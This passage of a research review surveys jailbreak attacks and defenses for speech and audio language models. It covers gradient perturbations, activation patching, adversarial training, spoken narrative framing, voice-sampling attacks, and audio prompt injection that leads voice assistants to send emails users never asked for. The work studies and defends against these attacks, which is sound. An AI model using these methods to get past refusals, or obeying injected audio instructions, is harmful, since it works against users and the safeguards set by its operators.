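By the same estimate, SpeechGuard's 24-decibel noise corresponds to around 1/255. Djanibekov and colleagues added noise at that level to their harmful questions, and a speech recognizer still got at least 99% of the words right in every category. They didn't test whether this noise would block attacks. Their results show that loud noise has serious drawbacks, but not how well quiet noise would protect a newer model.

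### Repairing the model's activations instead

The alternative that Djanibekov and colleagues prefer is activation patching, which changes numbers inside the model and leaves the recording alone. An activation is the output of one artificial neuron. The method compares each neuron's activations on the attacked recording with those on a clean version, and averages the absolute difference over the *L* positions in the sequence:

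$$d_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\left|a_i(x_m) - a_i(\tilde{x}_m)\right|$$

where *a_i* is the activation of neuron *i*, *x_m* the clean input at position *m* and *x̃_m* the attacked input at the same position. It then selects the neurons that differ most and overwrites their activations with the clean values while the model processes the attacked recording. Patching 5% of the activations in the language model blocked 96.3% of attacks with no loss in chat score. At 20%, it blocked 99.1%.

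Patching requires a clean version of the attacked audio, but a defender who had the original recording could simply give that to the model. In the safety test, the team patched with the true clean audio. In the usefulness tests, they approximated it with denoising software, as a real defender would have to. The 96.3% and the chat score of 6.80 therefore come from different setups. The denoiser alone blocked 99.2% of attacks, so patching with denoised audio might well be as safe as patching with the original, but the team doesn't report testing this. Patching also triples the computation needed for each answer.

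The team judged whether attacks had succeeded by checking the model's answers against a list of phrases, such as "Sure" and "I'm sorry". They acknowledge that this method can count garbled or irrelevant answers as safe. Another of their defenses, which adds a constant to certain activations, blocked 100% of attacks in a setting where the model got 86% of words wrong in transcription. The figures for white noise could be partly inflated in the same way.

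Djanibekov and colleagues argue that their patching defense holds against a highly capable attacker who can compute gradients through the model. But that attacker computed the perturbations on the undefended model and could not adapt them to the patching. In SpeechGuard, letting the attacker adapt to the defense raised the attack success rate from 2.5% to 68.2%.

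## What has later research confirmed or changed?

Later work confirmed that people with a speech model's weights can usually get past its refusals, and researchers also found perturbations that each work on many recordings. The Amazon group trained a model to withstand most attacks of the kind it had studied in SpeechGuard. But when other researchers compared attacks on ten public models, the most successful ones used ordinary-sounding speech and no gradients.

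### Training on attacked recordings

Peri and colleagues passed over adversarial training as too resource-intensive. A year later, Alexos and colleagues tried it with only four hours of harmful questions in synthesized speech (about 6,600 recordings) and up to 150 hours of harmless ones.

They began with speech models that could already transcribe speech and answer harmless questions. They then trained each model for another 100 epochs, or passes through a dataset, alternating between two kinds. In an adversarial epoch, the training program takes a small batch of harmful questions and runs the gradient attack on the current model for 30 or 50 steps, which gives perturbations that push it toward agreeing. It then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses those same perturbed recordings. The next epoch uses only harmless questions with helpful answers, to keep the model useful. In symbols,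 the adversarial epochs look for weights *θ* that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\ y_{\text{ref}}\big)\right], \qquad \delta^* \approx \arg\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\ y_{\text{aff}}\big)$$

where *y*_ref is a refusal, *y*_aff an agreement, and 𝔼 the average over harmful questions. The perturbation *δ** depends on the weights, so the program has to compute new ones as the model changes.

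Training takes a manageable amount of computation because there are few harmful recordings. The 6,600 recordings, at 50 attack steps each, need about 330,000 gradient computations per epoch, roughly twice as many as an epoch with all 160,000 harmless questions. The team used eight graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each.

The table shows the share of harmful questions that got a safe answer under the strongest attack.

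| Training | Flan-T5-large (%) | Flan-T5-XL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 4.5 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary safety training | 7.6 | 48.5 |
| Adversarial, with 25 hours of harmless speech | 25.8 | 18.2 |
| Adversarial, with 50 hours | 33.3 | 60.6 |
| Adversarial, with 150 hours | 19.7 | 71.2 |

This was a demanding test because the attacker computed the perturbations on the adversarially trained model itself, and a single step of the attack could change each audio sample as much as all 100 steps combined in SpeechGuard. With steps a twentieth of that size, the larger model gave safe answers 93.9% of the time after adversarial training and 81.2% after ordinary safety training.

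The results depend heavily on the amount of harmless speech used in training. With only 25 hours, adversarial training left the larger model far less safe than ordinary safety training did, while the smaller model did best with 50 hours. The abstract reports relative gains of 45% to 300% from training on four hours of harmful and 150 hours of harmless speech, but the 300% figure matches only the smaller model's result with 50 hours of harmless speech. With 150 hours, the smaller model's gain was 159%.

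The test had only 66 questions, so 71.2% is 47 questions and 48.5% is 32. If the lenient judge model again caught only 65% of unsafe answers and never flagged a safe one, the true safety rates for the larger model would be about 56% and 21%. Adversarial training would still be clearly better, but the model would give unsafe answers to nearly half of the questions. Alexos and colleagues don't report how often the models refused harmless questions, so some of the added safety may come from refusing more questions of all kinds.

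### One perturbation for many recordings

Researchers have since used gradient attacks on many public models. Chen, Kim and colleagues report that one such attack, AdvWave, succeeded on over 90% of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Kang, Xu and Li, who presented AdvWave in 2025, designed it to work even on audio encoders that obstruct the attacker's gradient, for instance by converting sound into discrete units.

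In SpeechGuard, a perturbation made for one question rarely worked on another, but Peri and colleagues had computed each perturbation on a single recording. Later teams got much better results by computing one perturbation on many recordings. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) made perturbations that cause the audio encoder's output for almost any recording to resemble its output for a chosen phrase. The attacker needs only the encoder, which is often public even when the language model is secret. On Qwen2-Audio, the only model they tested, their three perturbations succeeded 72.8% to 92.6% of the time, while random noise never succeeded.

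Ziv and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model's transcription exactly matched the target phrase. The attack therefore makes a model mishear the audio, but a model that mishears it as a harmful question can still refuse to answer. They also allowed perturbations 20 times larger in amplitude than SpeechGuard did.

*GRM* gives more direct evidence on jailbreaks. Its attack alters the spectrogram, which records a sound's energy at each frequency over time. A single perturbation per model, trained on 416 spoken requests, succeeded on an average of 88.5% of 104 new requests across four public models, compared with 17.8% for unaltered speech.

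A third study, Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026), *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, found reusable perturbations much less effective. The harmful request was written, and the perturbation was in an accompanying clip of speech or music. The team computed each perturbation on eight requests and tested it on 480 others, using four recent models. Audio-only attacks were consistently weaker than attacks that added a computed string to the text. Combining the two raised the success rate to 1.5 to 20 times that of a single-input attack.

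Krishnan and colleagues limited the change in each audio sample to 0.001, the same limit SpeechGuard's settings implied. A change that small may be enough for one recording but too small for hundreds of requests, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

### Noise against reusable perturbations

Reusable perturbations may also be harder to stop with noise. In *GRM*, adding Gaussian noise reduced the number of successful attacks on Qwen2-Audio from 96 to 95 out of 104, while smoothing the audio reduced it to 59. SpeechGuard's perturbations had to work only once, on one recording. A reusable perturbation has to work on many recordings, so it must tolerate a lot of variation, which could explain why a little noise doesn't break it.

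Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SmoothGuard*, extended the noise defense to images and added a vote, which noise flooding lacks. Their system answers each request ten times, once with the original image and once with each of nine noisy copies. It sorts the answers into two groups by meaning and returns the most typical answer from the larger group. They designed the method for audio as well but tested it only on images.

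The defense lowered the average attack success rate from 41.4% to 23.5% on the model LLaVA-1.5 against an adversarial image meant to work with many different requests. On Qwen2.5-VL, which already resisted the attack well, the rate fell from 3.5% to 1.8%. Both reductions are much smaller than the 90% or more in SpeechGuard. A vote helps only if noise breaks the attack in most of the copies, and otherwise it selects the harmful answer. Su and colleagues made the adversarial image in advance, so their results don't cover an attacker who adapts to the defense.

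### Why perturbations rarely transfer

Attacks still don't transfer reliably between audio models. The perturbations in *GRM* were mostly specific to one model, even though all four models use the same audio encoder, OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3. The main exception was Qwen2.5-Omni's perturbation, which raised the attack success rate from 26.0% to 71.2% on LLaMA-Omni2 and from 6.7% to 70.2% on MERaLiON. It also made both models worse at understanding speech. Word error rates rose from 11% on clean audio to 43% for LLaMA-Omni2, and from 5% to 29% for MERaLiON.

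In a test with 50 requests, Chen, Kim and colleagues found that attacks did not transfer directly between Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni in either direction. This is weak evidence against transfer because LLaMA-Omni answered 41% of harmful requests without any attack, which makes any added effect hard to see. Perturbations computed on LLaMA-Omni also raised its own rate only to 61%, so there was little effect to transfer to Qwen2-Audio.

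The evidence on images is much broader. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 models that accept images and text, and found it very difficult to make an image that jailbroke many of them. Jailbreaks partly transferred between models that started from identical weights and differed only in some later training.

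Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed an explanation for why attacks on a model's input can transfer to other models, while attacks on its internal representations usually can't. Models trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs for the same input, but they may represent that input internally in very different ways.

They proved this for a simple case. Suppose a network computes *w* · *φ*(*x*), where *φ*(*x*) is its internal representation of the input and *w* a list of weights. A second network can compute exactly the same function with the representation *Q*⁻¹*φ*(*x*) and the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is any invertible matrix. Adding *δ* to the representation changes the two outputs by different amounts:

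$$\Delta_1 = w \cdot \delta, \qquad \Delta_2 = w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

Suppose *Q* is a random rotation in *H* dimensions and *δ* is the best attack on the first network. On average, the effect of *δ* on the second network is about √(2/(π*H*)) times as large as on the first, and it is as likely to help the attacker as to hurt. Qwen2-Audio's internal vectors have 4,096 dimensions, which makes the ratio about 1.2%.

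Gupta and colleagues treat text as the input these models share. They consider images closer to changes in the representation, because an adapter turns each image into vectors and puts them directly into the language model. In their experiments, computed text strings transferred to some models with up to 100% success, but image jailbreaks transferred only between models that represented images similarly.

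The explanation would fit speech models, which also use a separately trained module to turn sound into vectors. But speech models match the proof less clearly, because a waveform is an input too. Gupta and colleagues also didn't test audio.

### Attacks that need no gradients

If text is what the models share, an attacker without access to the weights might do better with spoken text jailbreaks than with audio perturbations. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a speech synthesizer to turn text jailbreaks into audio and tested them on recent models trained jointly on text and audio. The spoken jailbreaks matched and often outperformed attacks designed for audio, and they transferred well between models.

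The team argues that this follows from good speech understanding. If a model represents a spoken request and its written version in nearly the same way, it should respond to them in nearly the same way. They measure the gap between the two sets of representations by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If the divergence is at most *δ*, then

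$$\left|P_{\text{audio}}(\text{unsafe}) - P_{\text{text}}(\text{unsafe})\right| \leq \sqrt{\delta/2}$$

With a divergence of 0.02, for example, the chance of an unsafe answer can differ by at most 10 percentage points. With a divergence of 2 or more, the bound allows any difference.

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared five attacks and two defenses on ten public models. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in synthesized speech, and a judge model labeled the answers. Three of the attacks reword the request. The other two try up to 20 versions of each request and count as successful if any works. One of these two varies the speaker's language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed, and the other applies audio effects such as echo, compression and noise.

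| Attack | No defense (%) | Guard model (%) | Defensive prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Spoken text jailbreak | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Narrative framing, such as fiction or role-play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Request hidden among harmless material | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Repeated sampling of voices and accents | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Repeated sampling of audio effects | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
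| Average | 24.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| *Harmless requests refused* | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

The averages include the row without an attack. For the five attacks alone, they would be 28.0%, 19.0% and 7.7%.

Changing the voice was the most successful attack, at 45.8%, but it had 20 tries, while the rewording attacks had one. The extra tries don't fully explain its success, since audio effects also had 20 and succeeded only half as often. Narrative framing reached 37.6% with a single try and took about 12 seconds per request, compared with 75 for changing the voice. It needs no access to the model's weights and no knowledge of audio processing.

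Neither defense was satisfactory. The guard model, a separate classifier that screens the audio first, stopped nearly all the spoken text jailbreaks but hardly affected the sampling of voices. The defensive prompt, a standing safety instruction to the model, worked against every attack but raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%.

Feng and colleagues ran neither SpeechGuard's attack nor its defense. They used random noise only as one of the effects an attacker can try. Their results therefore don't show whether a gradient attack would exceed 45.8% on these models, or whether noise flooding would reduce usefulness less than the defensive prompt does.

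SpeechGuard appears twice in their survey of the field. They class its attack as a signal attack, which alters the waveform and usually leaves the words intact. They list noise flooding among the defenses that need no training and clean the input before it reaches the model. Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, makes a broader distinction between attacks that change one type of input and attacks that exploit the interaction between several. SpeechGuard's attack is of the first kind.

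### Commercial voice models

SpeechGuard did not test any commercial products, but later researchers have attacked several. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who tampers with a recording that someone else then gives to a voice assistant. The attacker wants the assistant to misbehave, for example by sending an email the user never asked for. On 13 public models, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the type of misbehavior.

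The team then took recordings that had worked on local copies of public models and sent them to three voice models hosted by Microsoft and Mistral AI. The attacks succeeded 53% to 98% of the time on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 52% to 97% of the time on Mistral's Voxtral Mini. These two barely count as transfer attacks, because the attacker had a public version of each model.

Voxtral Small is a better test because it has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different language model, with 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. Recordings computed on Voxtral Mini worked on it 14% to 65% of the time, and they triggered unauthorized actions in 41% of attempts. A company that publishes a small model may therefore be helping attackers develop attacks on its larger ones. The researchers reported the weaknesses to both companies.

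The evidence on OpenAI's and Google's voice models comes mainly from attacks that change how a request sounds. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) kept the words of each request and changed the tone of voice. On GPT-4o, this worked in 15 of 95 attempts (about 16%), compared with about 2% for control recordings with the same words. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, it worked 21.2% of the time, compared with 2.3% to 3.4% for the controls. In a small test with three human speakers, a panicked voice succeeded in 25 of 60 recordings and a commanding one in 19.

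The attack in *Now You Hear Me* (2026) combined persuasive wording with a matching vocal delivery and outperformed AdvWave on GPT-4o Realtime, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni. On GPT-4o Realtime, its success rate was 7% to 11% higher than AdvWave's in relative terms, depending on the set of requests. Much newer models have since been released and may respond differently.
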